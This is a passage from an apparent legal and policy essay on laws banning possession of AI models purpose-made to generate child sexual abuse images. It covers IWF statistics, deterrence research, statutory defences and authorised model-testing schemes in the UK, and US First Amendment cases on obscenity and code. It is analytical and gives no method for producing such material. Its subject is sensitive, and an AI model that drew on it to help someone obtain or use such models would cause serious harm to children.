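The charity's analysts found 6,310 AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That is 2.8 times the average for a half-year in 2025. (The Internet Watch Foundation's own annual figures put the 2025 total slightly higher, at 4,586, which was about 1% of all the abuse images it acted on that year.)

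These are counts of images that analysts saw and judged illegal under UK law. They leave out images that people made at home and never shared. They don't measure the number of offenders or models, or the number of victims, since makers sometimes produce large sets showing the same child. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* adds that its totals depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports.

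Anyone who counted only still images would have thought the problem shrank in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 15,036 AI-made images and videos over 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 were from 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from nearly 7,000 to about 4,600. Over the same period, the number of reports containing AI-made material rose from 193 to 491. The charity's analysts think some offenders switched to video when better video models came out.

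The rise in 2026 can't show that the British ban on purpose-made models has failed, because the ban was not in force during those six months. A fall next year would not show that it had worked either, because the images come from all over the world, and a British law could stop every British offender and barely change the total. Better enforcement might also push the count up for a while if it led analysts to new sites.

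To test the law, researchers would need a more direct measure of what it forbids, such as the share of computers seized in child abuse cases that contain a purpose-made model. If the police recorded this in the same way before and after the offence began, a fall would be modest evidence that fewer offenders were keeping such models, though they might have moved to hosted services instead.

### Whether the threat of prison would deter anyone

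In *Economic Note 1008* (February 2025), the UK Home Office said the threat of legislation "should deter some criminal activity". It estimated that the new offences and the border power would together cost between £28 million and £88 million, but did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the evidence.

Research on deterrence gives some reason to doubt that the offence would reduce harm. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people far more than the length of the sentence. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children. At 1,000 arrests a month, the police arrest the equivalent of 1.4% of that number each year. The comparison is crude, because many of the 840,000 may never have committed a crime. But someone who only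 downloads an adapter and keeps it at home must run a smaller risk of arrest than someone who trades images. If Nagin is right, a five-year maximum sentence would deter that person little more than a two-year maximum.

A ban might still deter people who are curious but undecided, especially if they learn of it just before they act. In 2022 Jeremy Prichard and colleagues published an experiment with a decoy website that advertised pornography with performers who looked barely eighteen. Visitors were less likely to try to enter if they saw a warning that such material might be illegal or that the police could trace them, even though the risk of being caught was the same for everyone. A host or search engine could show a similar warning to people looking for purpose-made models, and it would be more convincing if downloading one were a crime.

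Evidence from past drug laws is mixed. In 1999 the Czech Republic made it a crime to possess more than a small amount of an illegal drug for personal use. Researchers led by Tomáš Zábranský evaluated the change for the government and found that drugs did not become harder to get and the number of new users did not fall. In 2016 Britain banned the supply of most "legal highs" but generally left possession alone. A Home Office review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling them, though street dealers had taken over some of the trade and many homeless people were still using them.

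Both examples favour acting against suppliers. But closing the shops affects existing drug users because they have to keep buying, while C needs to download the weights only once. A ban on supply would therefore not affect the copy C already has. This is the best reason to think a possession offence might add something for weights even where it added little for drugs.

### Whether viewing images leads to abuse

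Supporters of a ban often also claim that people who look at abuse images become more likely to abuse children. The Internet Watch Foundation lists a higher risk of such abuse among the harms of AI-made images. If that is right, each model removed could protect children who appear in no image.

The appeals court in Anderegg's case upheld the dismissal of one charge on free-speech grounds. In a footnote, it looked at some of this research and called the results "inconclusive". It quoted a 2021 US Sentencing Commission report, which found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during their offence. The court did not explain what counted as aggravating conduct, so the figure can't be taken as the share who had abused a child in person.

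The figure also does not show that the images caused the other conduct. Someone with a strong sexual interest in children may both collect images and abuse a child, and might have abused the child without seeing an image. In the opinion that Law.co published, the court also quoted the Commission's 2012 report, which said most research at the time suggested that viewing such images does not cause people to commit sex offences "in the absence of other risk factors". Some studies had found that, among offenders whom assessors already considered low-risk, how often they used pornography did not predict whether they would reoffend.

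Other research gives both sides some support. In 2011, Michael Seto and colleagues combined the available studies of online offenders. About 12% of the offenders had an official record of an earlier sexual offence against a victim in person, but in the smaller studies that asked them, 55% admitted to one. Only 2% were caught committing a new offence of that kind during follow-ups of eighteen months to six years after conviction. The first two figures suggest that people found with a collection of images have quite often abused someone in person. The third suggests that most people caught with images do not soon abuse a child, although much abuse never reaches the police, and arrest and supervision may have stopped some of them.

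In the same year, Milton Diamond and colleagues reported that recorded child sexual abuse in the Czech Republic had fallen during a period when possessing child pornography was legal there. The period began with the end of communist rule, when the police, the economy and much else changed too, so the effect of the images can't be isolated. Some people nonetheless take the study as evidence that images can substitute for abuse. An anonymous survey by the Finnish charity Protect Children suggests that viewing them may instead encourage it. Of the respondents, who were searching for abuse images on the dark web, 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing such material. The people who chose to answer may be unusual, and even honest respondents may not know whether the material led them to seek contact.

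None of these studies was about AI models. Being able to make any image on request could make people more or less likely to abuse a child than looking at existing images does. The evidence is too weak to support a long sentence for C on the theory that the adapter will turn C into an abuser. It is strong enough to justify police checking whether a child is in danger when they find such an adapter.

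There is still a case for a ban without this claim, because a survivor whose likeness is in C's adapter has a complaint whether or not C ever approaches a child.

### What a rarely detected offence can still do

An offence that the police seldom detect may still be useful once they have a suspect. Supporters of section 46A can point to possession of extreme pornography, which Parliament made an offence in 2008. The government expected about 30 cases a year, but within a few years prosecutors were bringing more than 1,000 charges annually, many after the police had seized a computer for some other reason. Section 46A could easily follow the same pattern, so a low detection rate does not mean few prosecutions.

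An extra charge may add little if C has both the adapter and a collection of illegal images, because the court will sentence C mainly for the images and may well order the two sentences to run at the same time. The charge matters more if the police find only the adapter. Without the offence, they might have to return the computer with the adapter still on it. Under section 46A, they can charge C, and a court can order that C not get the computer back. C could download another copy, but the police would then be monitoring C as a convicted offender.

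The power to search is probably the most valuable of these benefits. Suppose the police arrest a seller and find records of 300 customers who each paid for an adapter with an explicit description. If possession were an offence, they could seek warrants based on those records, and some of the searches would uncover images or a child in danger. An offence of possession with intent would allow much the same, because paying for an explicitly described adapter is good evidence that the customer intended to use it. A ban on possession alone has a clear advantage when the records show only that a customer received a certain file, because a hash can identify the file but not why the customer wanted it.

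The offence's effect on hosts is a weaker reason for punishing private possession. Section 46B(6) gives hosts a clear reason to remove a CSA image-generator as soon as they know about it, but a ban on supplying such models could give them nearly the same reason without making C a criminal.

For models like D's, even these secondary benefits are small. A hash list would identify unaltered copies of a listed model, and a licence rule might lead most law-abiding holders to delete their copies or apply for a licence. Would-be attackers are the least likely to comply. In the earlier example, a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic, so there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If nine in ten harmless holders deleted the file because of the rule, but only one in ten would-be attackers did, the chance of an attack would fall only to about 59%, although some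 900,000 people would have given up a useful program. It would fall to about 10% if would-be attackers complied as often as everyone else, but few people expect that. A licence rule would do far more if it applied before publication and kept the weights from reaching a million people.

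## Whom else the offence would catch

A weights offence would affect far more people than the police charged. The police would search some people and find nothing illegal, and others would give up lawful work because they, or their employers' lawyers, feared it might break the law.

### Who may have a CSA image-generator

Section 46B of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects people who have a CSA image-generator for certain purposes. The widest defence is for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for the purposes of criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. An analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation who examines C's adapter so that hosting sites can block it should have this defence. So should an expert whom C's lawyers hire to check the prosecution's tests.

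English law already had a similar defence for people who make an abuse image, but they must show that making it was necessary for one of those purposes. Section 46B requires only that the person acted for such a purpose. This easier test may not be enough to protect an analyst who runs the adapter, because doing so may produce an image, and the analyst would then need the stricter defence as well.

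Members of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have a defence for acts that are part of their agency's work. Staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, have one for their online safety work, which also covers outsiders who assist Ofcom. Because the intelligence agencies' defence covers only a "member", an outside engineer working for GCHQ would have to argue that the work was for preventing crime.

The defendant has to prove each of these defences. An analyst can do that with a job description and her employer's records. A volunteer who collected adapters on his own to expose a forum would find it much harder, and a jury might well suspect that he was an offender with a cover story.

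Section 46B has no defence for academic research. A university team that builds a filter to detect abuse images could argue that it was preventing crime. That argument is weaker for a criminologist who collects adapters to study how sellers price them, or a computer scientist who wants to know how often adapters memorise their training pictures. Like most criminology, their work may eventually help to prevent crime, but only indirectly.

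The omission is odd because people who possess the images, or a guide to making them, have a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court said that when the claimed reason is research, the court has to decide whether the defendant is a genuine researcher who had no alternative to having the material, or someone with an unhealthy interest who is pretending to do research. A criminologist who passed that test could lawfully possess abuse images but might go to prison for possessing the adapter that made them.

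Parliament may have worried that offenders would claim to be researchers. Some do, but *Atkins* shows that courts can treat such claims sceptically without rejecting all of them. Adding the same defence to section 46A would do little harm.

### Authorised testing in the UK

A child-safety tester checks a model's safeguards by trying to make it produce illegal images. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies that want to do this testing are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", so they can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

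Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State set up a scheme for authorised testers. These testers could investigate whether somebody made a model to create prohibited material, or test whether it can do so. They would have a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing CSA images and possessing a CSA image-generator. The government's first version of the scheme was only for investigating image-generators. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, described how ministers had widened the scheme to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images, and models that advise on grooming children.

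Ministers have had the power to create the scheme since 29 June 2026, but they must make regulations before anybody can be authorised, and section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft first. Until the regulations are made, testers have only the ordinary defences.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. It also promises a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' welfare. Ministers will be able to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend it and charge fees to recover the cost. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine.

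These controls are sensible for work that may produce images of child abuse, but they suit large organisations. Section 111 does not exclude universities, though a doctoral student with a small grant might struggle to pay the fees. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* refers to permission for "relevant organisations", which suggests that individuals may not qualify. The scheme is also limited to testing technology, so it would probably not help the criminologist who studies prices.

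Section 111 does not oblige developers to test their models either. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, some campaigners thought it did not go far enough, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

### Testers in the United States

American testers have no prospect of a scheme like this. Federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess many kinds of AI-made abuse images, with no exception for testing. A person charged with possession has a defence if he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That may protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but a proper test of a model involves many requests and might produce hundreds of images.

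Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that this risk deters developers from testing their models directly, even in good faith, and that Congress should give responsible testers legal protection. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a well-known company for trying to make its product safer, but the company's lawyers can't get a binding promise that they won't, and the employee who typed the request would face the charge personally. Developers can instead test related abilities where doing so is lawful and infer the rest, which is safer for the tester but tells them less about the model.

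There is a partial precedent for helping people who test models without passing a new statute. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge anyone under the main hacking law for good-faith security research. A similar policy on testing models would help, although a later administration could withdraw it and state prosecutors could ignore it.

In most American states, a professor can probably keep C's adapter if it contains no memorised illegal image, but can't safely run the tests that would show what it does. Once section 46A comes into force, a British professor could not safely keep the adapter without authorisation or a crime-prevention purpose.

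### Hosts, artists and people who download a lot

Section 46B gives internet companies three protections. A company that only carries data is not guilty if it didn't start the transmission, choose who received it, or choose or alter what it contained. A company that automatically stores temporary copies to speed up delivery is protected on similar terms. The third protects hosts that promptly remove a generator once they know about it.

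The protection for hosts applies only to storing a user's file. Many sites also run models so visitors can try them in a web browser. If a site did that with C's adapter, it would arguably be supplying a CSA image-generator, since the definition includes a service. It would then need to rely on the defence that it had no cause to suspect, which could be difficult if one visitor had complained about the adapter. A director or manager who consented to the offence, or deliberately ignored it, would also be guilty.

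A cautious host may respond by removing whole categories of models. In March 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly facilitating prostitution, and within days Craigslist closed its US personal ads, saying it could not take the risk. A hosting site might similarly remove every model like B's, along with the adapters that picture-book illustrators use to draw children. Such removals could therefore affect far more people than prosecutions do.

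Artists have a particular reason to worry in England and Wales, because the offence there extends to tools for making some drawings and cartoons. A drawing is a prohibited image only if it is pornographic, grossly offensive and sexually explicit in certain ways, so most serious art is not at risk. But if a comic artist trains an adapter on her own work, and some of her adult characters look young, a jury would have to decide what she meant the adapter to draw, without a finished drawing to look at.

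For ordinary downloaders, the main danger is probably a search. The police may take every phone and computer in the house, keep them for months and tell social services, and the suspect may lose his job before anyone decides whether to charge him. In Operation Ore, which began in 2002, British police worked through an American list of about 7,000 people whose card details appeared in the records of a business selling access to pornography sites, some of which had abuse images. By one widely repeated count, they searched about 4,300 homes and obtained about 1,450 convictions. They also removed 140 children from suspected danger, which is a strong argument for searching. But some people were on the list because thieves had used their cards, and more than thirty suspects reportedly killed themselves.

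Records of who bought an adapter would carry the same risk of mistaken identity as the records in Operation Ore. A seller's explicit description would at least make clear what the customer had paid for, which was not always clear in that case. Before searching a home, police could reduce the risk of mistaken identity by checking that the customer's own device had downloaded the file.

### What happened after earlier bans on tools

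Section 46A doesn't apply to D's language model and will never affect most security professionals, but a ban on dangerous language models would put them at risk of prosecution. The UK's testing scheme would not protect them, because its list of offences covers sexual and obscene material but not weapons or hacking. Ministers can add to the list, but a ban on such models would need its own exemption. That exemption would have to cover companies as well as students and volunteers, who also find many software flaws.

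Germany's § 202c, the 2007 offence on hacking programs, is the best-known test of how such people react. That summer, the developer of a program for checking wireless network security stopped working on it in Germany. Stefan Esser, a researcher, removed examples of attacks on a popular programming language from his website. A computer magazine reported the government's information security office to prosecutors because the office's website directed readers to a password-cracking program, but the prosecutors declined to act.

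The Federal Constitutional Court read § 202c narrowly two years later, which should have reassured most of these people. The episode shows that an unclear law can make careful people stop lawful work before anyone has prosecuted them. It doesn't show how much work Germany lost, and nobody seems to have counted the research done before and after the change. The known cases are mostly people who had published their tools and told the public what they were doing. A researcher who merely stopped keeping certain programs would have had little to announce.

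A better-documented case comes from the United States. In April 2001 a team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in technology for protecting digital music. The music industry had warned that publishing it could lead to legal action under the ban on tools for breaking copy protection. After Felten went to court and the industry said it would not sue, the team presented the paper that August. The threat clearly delayed the paper, but only by four months, and the researchers had the support of a university and good lawyers.

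In a 2016 survey organised through NTIA, 60% of security researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. However, the question was about reporting flaws rather than having tools, and people who say they might be deterred may not change what they do.

Research on abuse images has mostly continued, but the law makes it more awkward. When David Thiel found suspected abuse images in a public training dataset, he relied on matching technology and on child-protection organisations authorised to check the pictures. This worked because they were willing to help. A similar arrangement would be possible for models, but a handful of charities would then decide which questions researchers could ask.

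The evidence shows that vague bans on tools deter some lawful work, but not how much. Section 46A is likely to deter little because few researchers need a purpose-made adapter, but some of those who do are working to protect children. A ban on D's model would affect many more people, including those who repair the software that attackers exploit.

### An easy charge to prove

Markus Dubber's figure of one in five New York prison and jail sentences comes from a 2001 article about why the police like possession offences. American police had long used vagrancy laws to arrest people who looked likely to cause trouble, until the Supreme Court struck down a typical one in 1972. Dubber argued that possession offences came to serve the same purpose. The police need no victim or witness, and they can find the evidence by searching someone. They can then get a person they consider dangerous locked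 up without proving that he has hurt anybody.

William Stuntz, a law professor at Harvard, made a related argument about prosecutors the same year. A burglary can be hard to prove, but, he wrote, "proving possession of burglars' tools will be much easier". Defendants are also more likely to plead guilty when the charge is easy to prove. Stuntz thought this gave legislators and prosecutors a shared interest in adding offences. In his account, each new offence makes convictions easier to get, and hardly any voters object because they don't expect to be charged with it.

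Most of the New York sentences were for drugs, which an officer can find by searching someone's pockets. To find an adapter, the police would usually need to seize a device and have somebody examine it, so section 46A is unlikely to become a way of clearing people off street corners. But the police could use it as Dubber described against people they already suspect. If officers think a man is abusing children but can't prove it, they could instead charge him with possessing an adapter found on his laptop. Many people would welcome that, with some justification if he knowingly kept a purpose-made adapter. The danger is greater if the file is a model like B's, with a mixed or unclear purpose, because suspicion of the man may then persuade a jury that the offence covers the file.

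Stuntz's point about guilty pleas applies here. English judges usually take a third off the sentence of someone who pleads guilty at the first opportunity. This reduces a fifteen-month sentence to ten months, which is also below the twelve months that would put the offender on the sex offenders' register. A man who did not know what an adapter was, but thinks he has only an even chance of proving it, might sensibly plead guilty to a crime he did not commit.

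A plea bargain could also help a guilty person. Someone suspected of making images might offer to plead guilty to possessing the generator, an offence with half the maximum sentence. The prosecution would save the cost of a trial, but the public record would understate what he did.

Parliament often requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions before anyone can bring a charge that prosecutors might misuse. The same Act requires consent for possessing pornographic images of strangulation, which carries up to two years in prison, but not for possessing a CSA image-generator under section 46A. Section 46A should require it too, although it is a modest check because prosecutors can give consent on the Director's behalf.

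Both arguments apply much more strongly to a ban on D's model. If a million people had a banned language model and prosecutors charged 100 of them a year, the police would in effect choose the 100, and they would naturally choose people they already disliked or distrusted. A licence that most holders could easily get would reduce this problem, but only if most of them applied.

### What the alternatives would leave out

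The government could rely on duties for publishers and hosts instead of punishing possessors. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced in November that platforms would have to remove users as soon as they shared abuse material. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026), Ofcom proposed tougher rules on such material in the same week, including AI-made images, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. They must report to Parliament on their progress by the end of December 2026 unless they have produced draft regulations by then.

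These duties would affect the places where most people find models, and they don't require anyone to search a home. But section 248 defines an AI service as an internet service that can generate content, so somebody who runs a downloaded model at home is not providing one. Duties on companies would also do little about hidden forums, whose operators ignore regulators, or about the copies people already have.

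Another option is to let the police take the file without convicting its owner. English law already has a procedure like this for indecent photographs of children. The police give notice that they intend to keep the material, and the owner has a month to object. If he does, a magistrates' court decides. Parliament could apply the same procedure to purpose-made models. The police would no longer have to return a laptop with C's adapter on it, and C would not get a criminal record for something he may never have meant to use. But C could download the adapter again, and the police would find it harder to get a warrant than if possession were a crime.

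Heavier sentences for people who use purpose-made models would avoid punishing anyone who has done no harm. A judge could give a longer sentence for making the images if the offender used an adapter trained on a real victim. C would face no punishment under this approach until C made an image. Heavier sentences would do almost nothing to deter a biological attack with D's model, because the attacker would already face life in prison.

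An offence limited to making and supplying, like the one for fake intimate images, would cover more people than it first appears to. A man who trains an adapter on pictures of a neighbour's child has made it, so he would be guilty even if he never shared it. Encouraging a crime is also an offence in English law. In Operation Ore, when suspects had no images, prosecutors sometimes used payment records to charge them with incitement, the older version of that offence. Prosecutors could similarly charge a person who buys an adapter with encouraging its supply.

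This would not cover people who downloaded an adapter for free from a public page, people whose friend sent them one unasked, or people whose part in making or buying one the prosecution could not prove. Nobody knows how many such people there are. A possession offence would add a good deal if most offenders download free copies, which would make C the typical case, but little if most train their own adapters or pay for them.

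## Freedom of speech and the private home

A legislature may lack the power to enact even a sensible possession offence. In the United States, courts can refuse to apply a law that violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects a man who kept obscene AI-made images of children at home, so long as no real child appears in them. The court did not consider whether he could also keep the model.

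### From *Stanley* to the PROTECT Act

American law does not generally protect obscenity. Roughly, material is obscene if it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious artistic, political or scientific value.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the government "has no business telling a man" what to read or watch in his own home. In a footnote, the justices added that states could still make it a crime to possess things such as narcotics, firearms and stolen goods.

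The right to keep obscene films at home is limited. The Court later held that Congress may ban people from importing such films or carrying them across state lines, even for their own use. A person can therefore have a right to keep a film at home even though no one had a right to sell it to them.

The Court treats sexual photographs of real children differently. In 1982 it held that states may ban the sale of child pornography even if it isn't obscene, because making it involves abusing a child, and the child suffers again as the pictures circulate. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states ban possession at home too, in the case of a man who had four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents. The Court reasoned that Georgia had been trying to protect Stanley's mind from his own films, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for the photographs.

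In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any sexual picture that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-made ones. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Nobody had abused a child to make such pictures, so the reasons behind the earlier decisions did not apply. Congress had also not limited the ban to obscene material. The Court did not rule on a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children into sexual ones, because nobody had challenged it.

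Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which makes it a crime to possess an obscene picture of a minor whether or not the minor exists. The courts still had to decide whether the government could punish someone for keeping an obscene picture of a nonexistent minor at home.

| May the government punish possession at home? | Obscene | Not obscene |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a real child | Yes (*Osborne*) | Yes (*Osborne*) |
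| Picture with no real child | Undecided | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

### *United States v. Anderegg*

The undecided case was against Steven Anderegg, the engineer accused of making abuse images on his laptop with a general image model and added software, and of sending some to a child. The Independent reported that, according to a court filing, investigators found more than 13,000 AI-made images on his devices, many of them abusive.

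Anderegg faced four charges: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a child under sixteen, and possessing at least one of them. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, but the Seventh Circuit ruled against it on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026).

*Stanley* protects what a person keeps at home, so it did not protect Anderegg from the charges of sending images to others. The trial court also let the production charge stand, though he allegedly made the images on his own laptop. The appeals court did not rule on that charge because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge.

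The government first argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, and that Anderegg had used interstate commerce by downloading the model from the internet. The judges replied that the ruling in *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on their subject, and that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed a state line too.

The government then offered four reasons to treat these images like photographs of real children. The judges held that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002.

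- Offenders may use the images to groom children. The 2002 answer was that the government can't ban material for adults because it may fall into children's hands.
- The images may make abuse seem normal and so encourage it. The Court had required a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and the abuse.
- A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. The Court had found this implausible, since few people would risk prison by abusing a child if a computer-made picture would sell as well.
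- Realistic fakes make it hard to prove that any picture shows a real child. The Court had said that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The government could overcome the second answer if better research supplied the missing connection. According to the copy of the opinion on Law.co, prosecutors offered no new evidence and largely repeated their arguments from 2002. The third answer was partly a prediction, which has not come true so far. Convincing fakes are now cheap, yet AI-made images were only about 1% of the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation acted on in 2025. This weakens the Court's reason for dismissing the idea that banning fakes would reduce the trade in real images, though it doesn't show that the idea is correct.

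The judges said they had misgivings but had to follow the Supreme Court. Two of the three, Judges Lee and Kolar, added a separate opinion asking the Court for guidance. They noted that Justice Thomas had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make the laws on real images impossible to enforce, and that some experts think this has happened. They also raised the point, which the government had not, that if developers train image models on real abuse images, demand for AI-made images could create demand for real ones. This is really an argument about models, and it would bring a ban much closer to the one upheld in *Osborne*.

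Two scholars writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the Supreme Court to revisit the question. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Court should reconsider its 2002 reasoning because the justices at the time could not have imagined AI-made images on this scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, thinks *Anderegg* shows that the Court needs to clarify the law. By early December 2026 the press had reported neither a rehearing request nor a petition to the Supreme Court. The ordinary deadline for a petition passed on 23 November, though a justice can extend it by up to sixty days. For now *Anderegg* binds only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

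### From the images to the model

If Anderegg may keep the images, it seems to follow that he may keep the model, which is a step further from any harm. Courts also distrust laws that burden the means of producing speech, even when they don't restrict the speech itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about people who wanted to record police officers in public, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a right to publish recordings would be worth little without a right to make them.

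This is a good argument when people have a right to make and publish the material, but they have no such right with obscene images. *Stanley* gives a person the right to keep and watch an obscene film, but not to sell or import it, and the Supreme Court has never extended that right to making one. C needs the adapter only to make new images, since looking at existing ones doesn't take a model. If the state may punish C for making obscene images, it is hard to see why *Stanley* should protect a tool built to make them.

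But the production charge doesn't justify banning every model that can produce obscene images. A and many other people use general models to make pictures that the First Amendment fully protects. The 2002 decision also protects some sexual images of invented minors. The justices mentioned *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, two films with teenage characters in sexual scenes, which the 1996 law might have made criminal. An American ban on purpose-made models should therefore cover only those made to produce obscene images or sexual images of real children.

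*Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* give much less protection to an adapter trained on a real child. In *Anderegg* the government conceded that no image showed or could be linked to an actual child. The Supreme Court said in 2002 that altered pictures of real children are closer to the photographs that states may ban. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had pictures of girls' faces on naked women's bodies. A survivor's complaint against someone who keeps a model of her is the best moral argument for a ban, and probably the best legal argument in an American court.

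Until recently, most people with obscene images had received them from somebody else, and federal law can punish receiving them. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had received obscene cartoons of children by computer. But someone who uses AI to make images at home receives only the model. Congress could perhaps make it a crime to receive a purpose-made adapter over the internet, much as the Australian bill would, and so avoid a dispute about what people keep at home. That would work only if the adapter were not itself protected speech.

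### Whether code is speech

The closest cases concern computer programs. Programmers write source code in a language people can read. Another program usually translates it into object code, which a computer can run but hardly anyone can read.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court expressed no opinion on object code. It then withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing.

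The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor's challenge to the same export rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, and compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. But it sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the government could justify the rules.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeal in the DVD decryption case described earlier, the Second Circuit accepted that even object code can be speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other. The website still lost, because Congress had targeted what the program did to DVDs, not the information it conveyed to programmers. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than it needs to. So even the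 cases that popularized the slogan "code is speech" did not establish a right to distribute a working program regardless of what it does.

A newer case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company argued that all code is speech, but it lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*).

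The judges held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". They borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob one. They also compared code to pilots' navigation charts, which courts have treated as products even though they contain information. A court should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why.

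Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what the files did or what ideas they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add the missing details. The ruling does not establish that gun files are never speech. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the company petitioned in August. New Jersey declined to respond until the Court asked it to, and filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case. Even if it does, it may not reach the question about code, because Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) begins with a dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

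### When the file is numbers that nobody can read

Weights have an even weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares a few lines of code for a toy model with the model's weights. A beginner can follow the code, but even an expert can't interpret the list of numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. He argues that people use weights to make a computer do something, not to communicate with one another. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

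Whether people can read a file can't be the only test of whether it is protected speech, though. A digital photograph is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read, but a government could not use that fact to defend a ban on photographs of a protest. A better distinction is that the photograph's numbers record something a person chose to show. A model's weights don't record any particular picture, except for the few the model has memorised, and its output depends largely on the request.

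Rozenshtein accepts that users may have rights even if the weights are not speech. In his example, a video game's object code isn't protected, but the government can't ban the game because people have a right to play it. He adds that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. This point is less persuasive for possession than for publishing, because some users need their own copy, such as a hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company or a security tester whose requests hosted models refuse.

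Others disagree about how much protection users have. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. This seems wrong for somebody who spends an afternoon revising requests for a political cartoon, since the cartoon is that person's speech whatever tool produced it. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that courts should apply strict scrutiny to such regulations. This is the hardest test for a law to pass, because the government must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen a narrow way of serving it.

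Under the Third Circuit's approach, C would probably have no First Amendment claim to the adapter, because C communicates nothing by keeping it and uses it only to instruct a computer. A court could reject C's claim and still protect two researchers who exchange the same file to discuss how adapters memorise faces. Their claim would be stronger because the file is part of what they are discussing.

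The legislature's reason for the ban also matters. New Jersey restricted gun files because of the guns they can be used to make, but a ban on purpose-made image models exists because of what the pictures show. A defendant could therefore argue that the ban regulates the content of speech and should face strict scrutiny. The government's best response is to limit the ban to models made to produce pictures that nobody has a right to make.

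### Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention

In Britain, C could not rely on anything like *Stanley*, because possessing CSA images at home is already a crime there.

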